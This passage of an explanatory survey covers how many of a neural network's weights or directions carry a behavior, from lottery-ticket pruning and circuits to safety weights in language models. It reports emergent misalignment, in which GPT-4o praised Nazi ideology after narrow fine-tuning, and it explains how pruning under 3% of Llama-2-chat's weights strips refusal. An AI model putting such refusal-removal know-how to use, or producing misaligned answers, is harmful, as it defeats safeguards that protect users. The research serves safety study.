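# How Many of a Network's Degrees of Freedom Carry a Given Behavior

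## What is counted, and why the answer depends on the question

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Training sets these numbers, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots, have billions of them. A behavior is a pattern in a network's outputs, defined by a test set and a score, such as refusing harmful requests or solving school mathematics problems. Several lines of research have tried to measure how much of a network one behavior needs. The answers tend to be small, but they differ greatly in scale. In one experiment, training 13 numbers was enough to raise a model's score on school mathematics. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (Wei, Huang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that about 3% of the weights in the chat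 model Llama-2 are specific to safety, or roughly 200 million weights in the seven-billion-weight version.

These two figures do not contradict each other, because they count the degrees of freedom of different things. A degree of freedom is one number, or one independent direction, that someone can vary separately from the rest. It can belong to the weights, to a change to the weights, or to the numbers the network computes as it runs.

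### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an openly available model with about 14 billion weights, that list has 5,120 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, 48 in this model. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. Leaving out a rescaling step, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the work of layer $\ell$ as

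$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after that layer.

$\mathrm{Attn}$ stands for attention, which consists of several parallel attention heads. Each head computes how relevant the earlier tokens are to the current one and copies over a blend of information from them. $\mathrm{MLP}$ stands for multilayer perceptron, which works on one token at a time. In its classic form it computes $W_2\,\sigma(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2$, where $W_1$ maps the vector $h$ to a longer one, $\sigma$ applies a simple nonlinear function to each entry, and $W_2$ maps the result back to the original length. The entries of the longer vector are the neurons. In an example from *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), an attention head brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together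 in one token's stream, and an MLP layer combines them into the idea of the Golden Gate Bridge.

The weights are the entries of matrices such as $W_1$ and $W_2$, including the matrices in the attention heads. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes an input, so they differ from one input to the next.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which produces a base model. Developers then turn the base model into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they continue training it on example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own answers, each answer gets a reward score, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

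Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, care about the count largely because of two behaviors. The first is refusal, which developers deliberately train in and which means declining a request because fulfilling it would cause harm. If a small and identifiable part of the network carries refusal, anyone with a copy of the weights can easily remove it. The second is emergent misalignment, which is broad harmful conduct that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow harmful task. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, after fine-tuning on 6,000 coding answers that contained security holes, gave misaligned answers to a selected set of questions unrelated to code 20% of the time, compared with 0% before. In some answers, for instance, it praised Nazi ideology.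 Such models typically still refused openly harmful requests, so emergent misalignment is different from a loss of refusal. If a few directions carry it, developers could perhaps monitor or block them. If it is spread through the whole network, removing it cleanly looks much less likely.

### Weights, updates and activations

Weights are the obvious thing to count. A researcher sets some of them to zero and tests the subnetwork formed by the rest. The list of which weights are kept is called a mask.

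An update is the difference between the weights after further training and the weights before it, $\Delta\theta = \theta_{\text{after}} - \theta_{\text{before}}$. It has as many entries as the network has weights, but it may have far fewer degrees of freedom. For example, a 5,120 by 5,120 matrix has about 26 million entries. If the change to it is restricted to rank 1, the change can write to only one direction, and two lists of 5,120 numbers describe it completely. If both lists are fixed in advance and only a multiplier is trained, one degree of freedom remains, though adjusting it can still change all 26 million weights at once. An update with few degrees of freedom is therefore not evidence that few weights are involved.

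For activations, the natural unit is a direction, which is a fixed vector $v$ in the residual stream. Steering means adding $\alpha v$ to the stream, or removing the stream's component along $v$, without changing the weights. The degree of freedom is the strength $\alpha$.

A part can matter a lot in one of these senses and very little in another. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared a base model with a version fine-tuned to follow instructions. They copied the weights of a single head or neuron from the tuned model into the base model and measured how far an internal signal of instruction following recovered. They then repeated the test, copying that part's activations instead. Heads in the middle layers mostly gathered and routed the signal, while the best candidates for storing it in their own weights were in shallower layers. A part can look decisive when its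 activations are copied simply because it collects or amplifies what earlier parts produce.

Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, reports a sharper split between activations and weight updates. Nadaf had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read identical answers twice, once under a description of a reckless speaker and once under a description of a careful one, and extracted a small set of directions from the differences in activations. Removing those directions from the residual stream throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions had no effect. Removing the extracted directions from the weight gradient, which determines the weight update at each training step, left misalignment essentially unchanged, at 26.6% against 26.7%. This is one model, and the intervention that worked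 also eliminated the narrow behavior the training data taught, so it may be less specific to misalignment than the drop to zero suggests. Still, a count of activation directions clearly cannot be assumed to hold for update directions.

### Keeping, removing, training, switching

Even after deciding what kind of object to count, a researcher can ask four different questions: which parts they must keep for the behavior to remain, which they must remove for it to disappear, how few numbers they must train for the model to gain it, and how few they must change to switch it on or off.

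Barez and colleagues define the standard terms. A set of parts is necessary for a behavior if removing the set makes the behavior disappear, and sufficient if the behavior occurs with only that set active. For training and switching, a set is sufficient if changing it produces the behavior while everything else stays frozen. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tests both properties for a circuit, meaning a set of components and the connections, or edges, between them. It tests sufficiency by overwriting the signal on every edge outside the circuit and measuring accuracy. It tests necessity by measuring accuracy with only the outside edges left intact, which should fall close to zero if the circuit is necessary.

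An invented heating system shows how much the answers can differ. A house has a thermostat dial, a temperature sensor, a pump, two boilers that can each heat the house alone, a doorbell and some lights. The behavior is keeping the living room at 20 degrees on a winter evening. If we remove every part we can while keeping the room warm, four remain: the dial, the sensor, the pump and one boiler. Removing just one part, the pump, is enough to make the room cold. If all the parts are present but the sensor reads wrong and the pump runs slow, two adjustments bring the room to 20 degrees. Turning the heating on or off for the night takes a change to one number, the dial setting.

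A thermostat dial controls a house's temperature with one number, and discovering it would teach someone something useful about the house. But the dial produces no heat, and it would do nothing in a house without a boiler. Likewise, when training or steering a very small number of quantities produces a behavior, that small number may reflect elicitation, which brings out an ability the model already has. A reader unfamiliar with this distinction could mistake the number for the size of the ability. Barez and colleagues similarly caution that finding a direction that turns refusal up or down does not show that it is the only such direction, or that it captures everything the model does when it refuses.

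Removing the boilers one at a time misleads in the opposite way. The room stays warm each time, so a researcher would conclude that neither boiler matters, although there is no heat without a boiler. The two boilers form an OR gate because either is enough, while the pump and the boiler supply form an AND gate because the house needs both. In such systems, a removal stops the behavior only if it breaks every set of parts that could have produced it. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that the smallest circuit that reproduces a behavior contains every edge of each AND gate but only one edge of each OR gate, so it leaves out the backups. It also shows that the smallest complete set, meaning one whose removal eliminates the behavior, contains every edge of each OR gate but only one edge of each AND gate.

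The asymmetry also appears in activation patching, a standard tool in which researchers run a model on two prompts and copy chosen activations from one run into the other. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with a toy circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and one neuron turns the pair into "Prize". When researchers patch activations from the "Nobel Peace" run into a run on random words, the neuron alone restores the answer. When they patch in the other direction, replacing any one of four components breaks it: the neuron, the head, or the vector for either word. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

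### Backup parts in real models

Some components of language models act as partial backups for others. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a seven-billion-parameter model while it completed factual statements. They found that a later attention layer often contributed more, partly making up for the disabled one. Heimersheim and Nanda put that compensation at about 70%, so measuring importance by removal would show only about 30% of the original contribution.

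Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that "backup" is the wrong picture. They studied models judging statements true or false, and instead of deleting the one or two neurons that carried most of the verdict, they turned the signal in those neurons down by degrees. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the signal, with 1 for intact, 0 for absent and −1 for reversed. For 68 of the 81 downstream units they tested across four models, the unit's contribution to the verdict followed a straight line,

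$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ was negative in 52 of the 68 units. These units push against the key neurons all the time, and deleting those neurons only ends the push. This is like a cooling fan that slows when the boiler fails, in a house with no second boiler. Ahmad and colleagues picked the units for their visible links to words about truth and falsity, so the proportion may not hold elsewhere. Under either explanation, the effect of removing a part understates what it was doing.

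### The choices behind a count

Researchers have to decide what counts as showing the behavior. To score refusal, Wei and colleagues check replies to 100 harmful instructions for typical phrases of rejection and count any reply without one as a successful attack. For emergent misalignment, the choice of questions alone can change the result a lot. Nadaf notes that the original experiment found 20% misaligned answers on eight selected questions and 6% on a list of 48. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) note that the choice of judge and the cutoff score also matter. They want a stricter definition, under which fine-tuning must cause the increase in misalignment, both the prompts and the harmful content must lie outside the training domain, and mere loss of competence does not qualify. They also divide misalignment into eight behaviors, including deception,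 sycophancy and discrimination, and find that models with nearly the same overall rate can differ a lot in which behaviors increased. A search for the parts behind "emergent misalignment" could therefore find different parts in two models with identical scores.

The number of trainable dimensions a task needs also depends on the target loss and the starting weights. In *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks*, Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained small image classifiers whose weights could move only within a random slice of weight space, $w = A\theta + w_0$, where $w_0$ is the starting point, $A$ is a fixed random matrix, and training adjusts only the $d$ numbers in $\theta$. As $d$ grew, the chance of reaching a target loss jumped from about 0 to about 1 around a threshold. Demanding a lower loss raised the threshold. Starting from weights that had already had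 a few steps of ordinary training lowered it, at least for the more demanding targets.

The count also depends on the unit, and papers use "neuron" for different units. *Towards Understanding Safety Alignment* (2024) notes that the word can mean a single dimension of any activation, and reserves it for the entries in the middle of an MLP. Wei and colleagues use it for a single weight. In the gated MLPs now common, each MLP neuron has three lists of weights, as Sun and colleagues explain, so in a model of width 5,120 one MLP neuron equals 15,360 neurons in Wei's sense. The method of removal also affects the result. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) reports that a circuit's score changes when researchers remove edges instead of whole components, and that it tends to drop when they replace the removed activations with ones from other prompts instead of an average.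 Comparison with random circuits is one sensible safeguard. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of edges of the same size, and every circuit outperforms all 100.

The choice of parts can itself cost more than the parts. Suppose a network has a million weights and a researcher keeps the best 5%. That leaves 50,000 numbers, but the mask is information as well, and writing down which 50,000 out of a million survive takes up to about 286,000 bits. Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024), in *No Free Prune*, propose an effective parameter count that includes both. Up to constants and logarithmic factors it is

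$$p_{\text{eff}} \approx \mathbb{E}\,\lVert m\rVert_1 + I(m; D),$$

the expected number of weights that the mask $m$ keeps, plus the mutual information between the mask and the training data $D$, which measures how much the mask depends on the data. A mask drawn without a look at the data adds nothing. A mask found by training the full network first may add a great deal. The theorem behind this covers networks that fit noisy data smoothly, to below the noise level, so it does not supply a general tariff for behaviors. The bookkeeping problem is general all the same. A steering direction in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is one degree of freedom once somebody has found it, but specifying it takes 5,120 numbers.

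## Pruning and lottery tickets: how few weights a whole task needs

The most straightforward way to count the weights a task needs is to delete weights until the score drops. Researchers have done this, which they call pruning, since at least the 1980s. The simplest method, magnitude pruning, sets the weights with the smallest absolute values to zero. These weights usually add little to the sums they enter, so removing them changes the output little, and some further training lets the remaining weights compensate.

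By 2018, pruning could remove more than 90% of a trained network's weights without reducing accuracy. This raised the question of why the removed weights had to be trained at all. Pruned networks trained from scratch had reached lower accuracy, but Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found that they could match the full network if they started from the right weights. Like most experiments in this section, theirs prune for a whole task, such as recognizing digits, rather than for one of a model's many behaviors.

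### The lottery-ticket procedure

The procedure has five steps.

1. Give a network random starting weights $\theta_0$ and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Delete a fraction of the smallest trained weights, and record the survivors in a mask $m$ of ones and zeros.
4. Rewind the survivors to their values in $\theta_0$. The result is $m \odot \theta_0$, where $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry.
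5. Train this subnetwork with the deleted weights held at zero, then go back to step 3.

Deleting 20% of the remaining weights each round leaves about 21% of the original weights after seven rounds and about 3.5% after fifteen. Frankle and Carbin called a subnetwork a winning ticket if, when trained alone, it matched the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps. The name refers to its starting weights, which were a lucky draw. Their lottery ticket hypothesis is that dense networks with random starting weights contain such subnetworks.

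These results are now historical, and the networks were very small. LeNet, with 266,000 weights, classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Its tickets learned fastest with 21% of the weights left and still matched the full network at 3.6%, or roughly 9,600 weights. Three convolutional networks with 1.7 to 4.3 million weights classified small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten classes. Their tickets were more accurate than the full networks until only about 2% of the weights remained.

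As a control, Frankle and Carbin kept each mask but drew new random starting weights. On LeNet, accuracy then began to fall when 21% of the weights remained, compared with 2.9% for the tickets with their original starting weights, so the mask alone could not explain the result. But on two of the convolutional networks, moderately pruned networks with new starting weights at first kept their accuracy or even improved, so the mask evidently helped even without the original weights.

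### Why larger networks needed a later starting point

The procedure failed on larger networks with standard training settings. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50, a network that classifies photographs from ImageNet, a much harder task, and rewound it to its random starting weights. It reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely better than the 73.1% from a random mask of the same size.

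They fixed this by rewinding the remaining weights to their values at an early step of training instead of at step zero. Rewinding to a point 0.8% of the way through training was enough for ResNet-20, 1.6% for VGG-16 and 5.5% for ResNet-50. When trained from those points, subnetworks with 16.8% of ResNet-20's weights and 1.5% of VGG-16's matched the full networks on CIFAR-10.

To find out why, Frankle and colleagues made two copies of a network at training step $k$, trained them on the same data in different random orders, and measured the error of blends $\alpha W_1 + (1-\alpha) W_2$ of their final weights. The copies have ended in the same low-error valley if the error stays flat along this line, and in different valleys if it rises in the middle. For every full network except LeNet, copies made at step zero ended in different valleys, and the blends did no better than guessing. At the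 most extreme sparsities, pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when their copies ended in the same valley, which began to happen at nearly the same step $k$ at which their accuracy recovered.

A natural reading is that the random order of the data influences where the network will end up during the first few percent of training, and after that the outcome is largely settled. A mask taken from a finished run fits the low-loss region that run reached. Training does not yet reliably reach that region from random weights, but it does from slightly trained ones. In these larger networks, then, the ticket is more than a lucky draw of random weights, because its starting values already contain what the unpruned network learned in its first steps. Frankle and colleagues stopped using the term "winning ticket" for these subnetworks for that reason.

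The mask carries information from the end of training. In *Unmasking the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Paul, Chen and colleagues (2022) treat choosing a mask as choosing a slice through weight space where all the deleted weights are zero. In the image classifiers they studied, a successful round of pruning chose a slice that crossed the low-error region around the previous round's solution, and retraining led back into that region. When a round failed, the slice appeared to miss the region. This also explains why pruning is done in rounds. Deleting many weights at once moves the network a long way, and where the error surface is steep, the network ends up too far from the region to return. Retraining between rounds then produces more small weights to delete.

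### Subnetworks of untrained networks

If a mask carries so much information, it might improve a network even when the weights are untrained. Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, found masks that gave untrained networks 86% accuracy on MNIST and 41% on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10% on either. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) examines this effect in a network small enough to inspect. Keeping a chosen 25% of one layer's starting weights, without training them, produced many of the weight patterns that encode features in the trained network. Training those weights then raised accuracy from 85.6% to 96.3%.

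In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) optimized the mask directly. They gave every weight a score and kept only the top-scoring share in each layer. Gradient descent adjusted the scores and left the weights unchanged. In a Wide ResNet-50 with 69 million random weights, they found a subnetwork with 30% of the weights that reached 73.3% accuracy on ImageNet. This matched a fully trained ResNet-34, which has about as many weights as the subnetwork. A fully trained Wide ResNet-50 reaches 78.1%.

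In that experiment, all the weights in a layer had the same size and only their signs were random, so the weights held no information about photographs. Everything the subnetwork had learned was in the mask, and specifying which 30% of 69 million weights to keep takes up to about 61 million bits. The method worked best when it kept 30% to 70% of the weights, so it did not favor small subnetworks. Ramanujan and colleagues attribute this to the number of possible masks being largest when about half the weights are kept.

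They conjectured that any sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that performs well untrained, a claim now known as the strong lottery ticket hypothesis. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020), in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, proved it for fully connected networks, with a random network twice as deep as the target and wider by a polynomial factor. Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, reduced the extra width to a logarithmic factor. To approximate a network of width $d$ and depth $l$ to within error $\epsilon$, with a chance of failure of at most $\delta$, it is enough to have a random network of depth $2l$ and width

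$$O\!\left(d \,\log \frac{d\,l}{\min\{\epsilon,\delta\}}\right).$$

They also proved that, for networks of constant depth, this is essentially the best possible.

The smaller bound comes from approximating each trained weight with a sum of several random weights. Suppose the target weight is 0.30 and the random weights available are 0.62, −0.35, 0.81, −0.48 and 0.17. None of these is close to 0.30, but 0.62, 0.17 and −0.48 add up to 0.31, so a mask that keeps those three and deletes the other two nearly reproduces the target. With $n$ random weights there are $2^n$ such sums, so the error can shrink exponentially as $n$ grows, and about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ random weights are enough to approximate each target weight to precision $\epsilon$. That is also roughly the number of bits needed to write down the target weight to the same precision, so the mask in effect encodes the trained weights.

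Pensia and colleagues' guarantee covers every target network of the given size at once, so the same random network can be pruned into a digit classifier or into a classifier that gets every digit wrong. The choice of mask determines which behavior results. Choosing a mask is therefore a form of learning, and Malach and colleagues show that it is no easier than training the weights. An efficient method guaranteed to find the best mask would also solve training problems that are believed to be intractable. Kumar, Luo and Sellke's effective parameter count is designed for this situation because it includes the information in the mask.

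Similar results exist for transformers. Otsuka, Chijiwa and colleagues (2025), in *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms*, proved that a random attention layer can be pruned to approximate any attention layer with the same input size, again with a logarithmic factor of extra width. They extended the proof to whole transformers, but only ones without the normalization (rescaling) layers that real transformers use. In an earlier experiment, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021), in *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, used the same random weights for every layer of a translation model and changed only the mask, so the same weights did a different job in each layer. On two benchmarks the model reached 98% and 92% of the scores of trained transformers. It used pretrained vectors for the input words and did clearly worse without them.

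### Whether a ticket shows where an ability is

The experiments show that these 2% of the weights are enough for the task, but not that the ability is in these weights.

Many different subsets of a network's weights can be enough for a task. Frankle and colleagues found that subnetworks chosen at random, then trained, matched the full VGG-16 as long as more than about 17% of the weights remained. Two random subnetworks of that size have an intersection over union (the weights they share, divided by all the weights in either) of only about 0.09, so it makes little sense to say that the ability to classify photographs resides in each of them. The threshold depends on how oversized the network is. For the much smaller ResNet-20, random subnetworks needed 80% of the weights. Below these thresholds, the mask (the choice of which weights to keep) has to be chosen well, but it still need not be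 unique. Two training runs that start from the same random weights usually end in different valleys of the loss landscape, and there is no particular reason to expect the masks computed from them to agree.

A ticket is also defined by how it trains alone, whereas in the full network it trains alongside other weights. Martinelli, Brea and Gerstner (2026), in *The Puzzling Success of Overparameterization*, tested the effect of those other weights. They trained networks with four hidden neurons to imitate another network of the same size, and kept the starting weights that led to success. Then they added a single neuron with random weights and trained again. Only about 65% of the runs succeeded, although every one contained a winning ticket. They also took tickets from one of Frankle and Carbin's CIFAR-10 networks and restored some of the deleted connections, with values chosen to oppose the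 ticket's first training step, and accuracy fell. The weights that pruning deletes are harmless at the end of training because training has made them so, and that depends on their starting values.

This undercuts a popular explanation of why large networks are easier to train. Frankle and Carbin had conjectured, and labeled as untested, that training finds and develops a well-initialized subnetwork, and that large networks train easily because they contain more candidates. Martinelli and colleagues work out what follows if each candidate succeeds or fails independently and one success is enough. With $N$ candidates that each fail with probability $p_0$, the chance that the whole network fails is at most

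$$P(\text{fail}) \le p_0^{\,N}.$$

A layer of eight neurons contains 70 groups of four. If each group failed nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the whole network would fail in fewer than one run in a thousand. In the experiments, wider networks failed less often, but the failure rate fell far more slowly than this calculation predicts. The groups are not independent, because they share neurons and each group's training depends on the others.

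Their own explanation is that extra neurons create ways out of local minima. A small network can get stuck at a local minimum, a point where every small change to the weights increases the error. Replacing one neuron with two copies and dividing its output weight between them leaves the network's function unchanged, so the slope of the error is still zero. But the two copies can now change separately, and the error usually falls in at least one of the new directions this allows. The minimum has then become a saddle point, where the error rises in some directions and falls in others. Martinelli and colleagues demonstrate this with a network of three hidden neurons that could not imitate one with four. After they split one of its neurons, the larger network's training slowed near the old minimum and then got past it.

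Martinelli and colleagues rely on theorems that go back to Fukumizu and Amari's 2000 work on two-layer networks, and most of the new experiments are tiny, so their account is better established as a mechanism than as a measure of how much width helps in a large language model. They also accept the lottery ticket hypothesis and reject only the usual explanation for it. If they are right, the size of a ticket measures how compactly a network can hold a solution once training has found it, and finding that solution may take many more weights.

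### Transformers trained with mostly zero weights

The networks described so far were trained densely and then pruned. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) instead applied magnitude pruning throughout training. After every step, they zeroed all but the largest entries of each weight matrix, gradually reducing the number they kept over the first half of the run. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few places, which discourages the model from spreading one concept over many neurons.

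The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two possible next tokens, and searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task to a fixed standard. A circuit's nodes are as small as single neurons or attention channels, and each edge is one nonzero weight. During the search, they froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation. When sparse and dense models predicted code equally well, the sparse models' circuits had roughly one sixteenth as many edges. Freezing only the nodes in the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary for the tasks as well as sufficient.

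The circuit for closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In an early layer, one neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. A second circuit, which tracks how deeply lists are nested, has 7 nodes and 4 edges. It averages a signal for open brackets over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute the average and cause mistakes. The complete model made those mistakes, and so did dense models of similar ability. A successful prediction like this is better evidence that a circuit describes what the model does than a low edge count is.

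These counts should be treated with caution, partly because Gao and colleagues chose circuits to read by hand that looked simple. The four main components of the quotation circuit have 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the task uses 9 of them. The components of the nesting circuit have 283 such edges, and the parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their simplified description add another 1,217. Freezing nodes at their averages is also a lenient test, and the circuits do not fully pass the strictest one, which replaces activations with values from other inputs.

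Among models with the same total number of weights, sparser ones had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Making the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights led to both smaller circuits and better predictions. Still, a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as a dense model of comparable ability. Gao and colleagues had not managed to keep the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they consider such models unlikely ever to reach the frontier.

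Pruning a dense model after training does not seem to be a substitute for training a sparse one. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) finds that the circuits in pruned vision transformers contain far fewer weights only because the whole models do. As a share of the surviving weights, the circuits are at least as large as before. The same concern partly applies to the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues report, because a sparse model has fewer edges between any given set of nodes. However, there is separate evidence that sparse training changes the weights themselves. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) finds that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models have an identifiable role, far more than in dense ones. In a dense model, one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute something different to each.

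The models people use are dense, so Gao and colleagues also tried to connect sparse models to dense ones. They trained a sparse model alongside a small dense one, with learned maps, called bridges, that translate each model's activations into the other's. They then changed one channel of the sparse model, which encodes the type of quotation mark, and carried the change across the bridge. This made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar experiment on another task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest that a sparse model trained this way on a narrow set of inputs could be used to study refusal or deception in a large dense model, with much less effort than explaining the whole model.

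## Pruning for one behavior: safety weights and neurons

Researchers use lottery tickets to count the weights a network needs for a whole task. To count the weights behind a single behavior such as refusal, they reverse the usual pruning method, deleting the weights that matter most for that behavior and checking that the model can still do everything else. To do this, they must score each weight by how much it matters to that behavior. Magnitude pruning can't provide such a score, because a weight's size is the same whatever the model is doing.

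### Scoring a weight

Researchers compute the two standard scores on a calibration set, a small collection of prompts and responses that display the behavior. For refusal, these are harmful requests and the model's refusals.

The SNIP score multiplies a weight by its gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight changes. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ here is low when the model finds the recorded response likely. Averaged over the calibration examples $x$, the score is

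$$I_{\text{SNIP}}(W_{ij}) = \mathbb{E}_x\,\bigl|\,W_{ij}\cdot \nabla_{W_{ij}}\mathcal{L}(x)\,\bigr|,$$

which estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. The Wanda score needs no gradient. It multiplies the size of the weight by the size of its input,

$$I_{\text{Wanda}}(W_{ij}) = |W_{ij}|\cdot \lVert X_j\rVert_2,$$

where $X_j$ lists the values that input $j$ takes over the tokens of the responses.

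An invented example shows how they differ. A unit has two incoming weights, 0.9 and 0.2, and the refusal consists of two tokens, "cannot" and a comma. The larger weight's input is 1 at "cannot" and 0 at the comma, while the smaller weight's input is 0 at "cannot" and 6 at the comma. Raising the unit's output by 1 lowers the loss by 2 at "cannot" but by only 0.1 at the comma.

| Weight | Size of input | Gradient | Wanda score | SNIP score |
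|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | −2 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| 0.2 | 6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | 0.12 |

Wanda measures a weight's effect on the layer's immediate output, and it ranks the smaller weight higher because that weight's input is large. SNIP estimates the effect on the final response and ranks the larger weight higher because the refusal depends far more on "cannot" than on the comma. SNIP extrapolates from tiny changes to a single weight, so it can underrate weights that compensate for each other.

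### Separating refusal from general ability

Wei and colleagues applied these scores to the 7- and 13-billion-weight versions of Llama-2-chat, a model family from 2023. The weights with the highest safety scores were not specific to safety. Removing them from the smaller model ended its refusals but also lowered its average accuracy on six tests of language understanding and reasoning from 0.58 to about 0.35. To refuse a request for help with fraud, a model must understand it and write a coherent sentence, so weights that every response needs will also score highly on refusals.

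Wei and colleagues dealt with this by scoring every weight a second time, on ordinary instructions from which they had filtered out anything related to safety. They then took a set difference,

$$S(p,q) = S^{s}(q) - S^{u}(p),$$

where $S^{s}(q)$ is the top $q$ percent of weights for safety and $S^{u}(p)$ is the top $p$ percent for general ability, or utility. In the example above, the weight of 0.9 would drop off the list if it also ranked high on ordinary instructions.

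The remaining set contained less than 3% of the weights. Without them, the models complied with most of the harmful requests they had previously refused and kept most of their general ability. When the requests came with adversarial tricks, removing less than 1% was enough, so the count depends on how adversarial the test is. For comparison, deleting a random 10% of the weights reduced accuracy to below 0.5.

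Wei and colleagues also counted directions instead of single weights. A typical weight matrix $W$ in the smaller model can write to 4,096 independent directions. They found the directions that carry most of the matrix's output during refusals, and did the same for ordinary responses. Let $\Pi^s$ be the projection that keeps only the main refusal directions, and $\Pi^u$ the projection that keeps only the main ordinary ones. Then

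$$\Delta W = (I-\Pi^u)\,\Pi^s\, W$$

is the part of the matrix that writes to the refusal directions, minus whatever also lies along the ordinary ones. Removing a $\Delta W$ of rank below 100, or about 2.5% of 4,096, also disabled refusal at little cost to general ability.

The 3% and 2.5% figures measure different things, since even a low-rank change can alter every entry of a matrix. A rank-100 change to a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix takes about 800,000 numbers to write down, nearly 5% of the number of entries in the matrix.

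A separate comparison in the same work shows that many parts of the network carry information about harm but contribute little to refusal, which is why researchers delete parts instead of only reading them. For more than half of the attention heads, a simple classifier could tell harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy from that head's activations alone. Yet removing the heads with the best classifiers disabled refusal less effectively than the set difference did, for the same loss of general ability.

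How cleanly refusal separates from general ability also depends on training. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) applies Wei and colleagues' procedure to four models before and after fine-tuning meant to make refusal more robust. In three of the four original models, removal disabled most refusals and lowered accuracy on harmless tasks by less than 8%. After the fine-tuning, disabling as many refusals lowered accuracy by about 19%. The 3% figure therefore depends partly on how Meta trained Llama-2-chat.

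### Safety neurons

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, asked which MLP neurons are enough to make an unsafe model safe. They took a supervised fine-tuned model and trained a copy of it to prefer harmless answers. The training only rescaled the neurons' activations and left the original weights unchanged, so each neuron kept its meaning. They then ranked the neurons by how much their activations differed when the two models generated text.

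To test the ranking, they ran both models side by side and, at every token, copied the activations of the top-ranked neurons from the safer model into the other one. Copying about 20,000 neurons recovered over 90% of the safer model's safety score. Those neurons made up 5.7% of the total in Llama-2-7B, 4.4% in Mistral-7B and 2.9% in Gemma-7B. Copying the same number of random neurons from the same layers had no effect. The result held on four collections of harmful prompts. When they repeated the training with five random seeds, the selected neurons overlapped by more than 95%.

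These neurons also affect helpfulness. When Chen and colleagues trained another copy of the model to be more helpful, about 15,000 of the neurons it relied on were also safety neurons. Copying the helpful model's activations for these shared neurons into the safe model made it more helpful and less safe, and copying in the other direction did the reverse. The two behaviors depend on different activations of the same neurons. Taking a set difference would discard these neurons, although they evidently account for much of the effect.

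The experiment shows that copying the values of 20,000 neurons from an aligned model is enough to transfer safe behavior. The 5% also doesn't measure how much it takes to specify that behavior, because the aligned model had to compute new values at every token by processing the same text.

### Whether different datasets lead to the same weights

Chen and colleagues varied the random seed but kept the same training data. If safety has a fixed place in the network, the choice of harmful examples should not matter much either. Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, tested this with four published methods for finding "safety regions". The methods work on different units:

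- The scores used by Wei and colleagues, SNIP and Wanda, select single weights.
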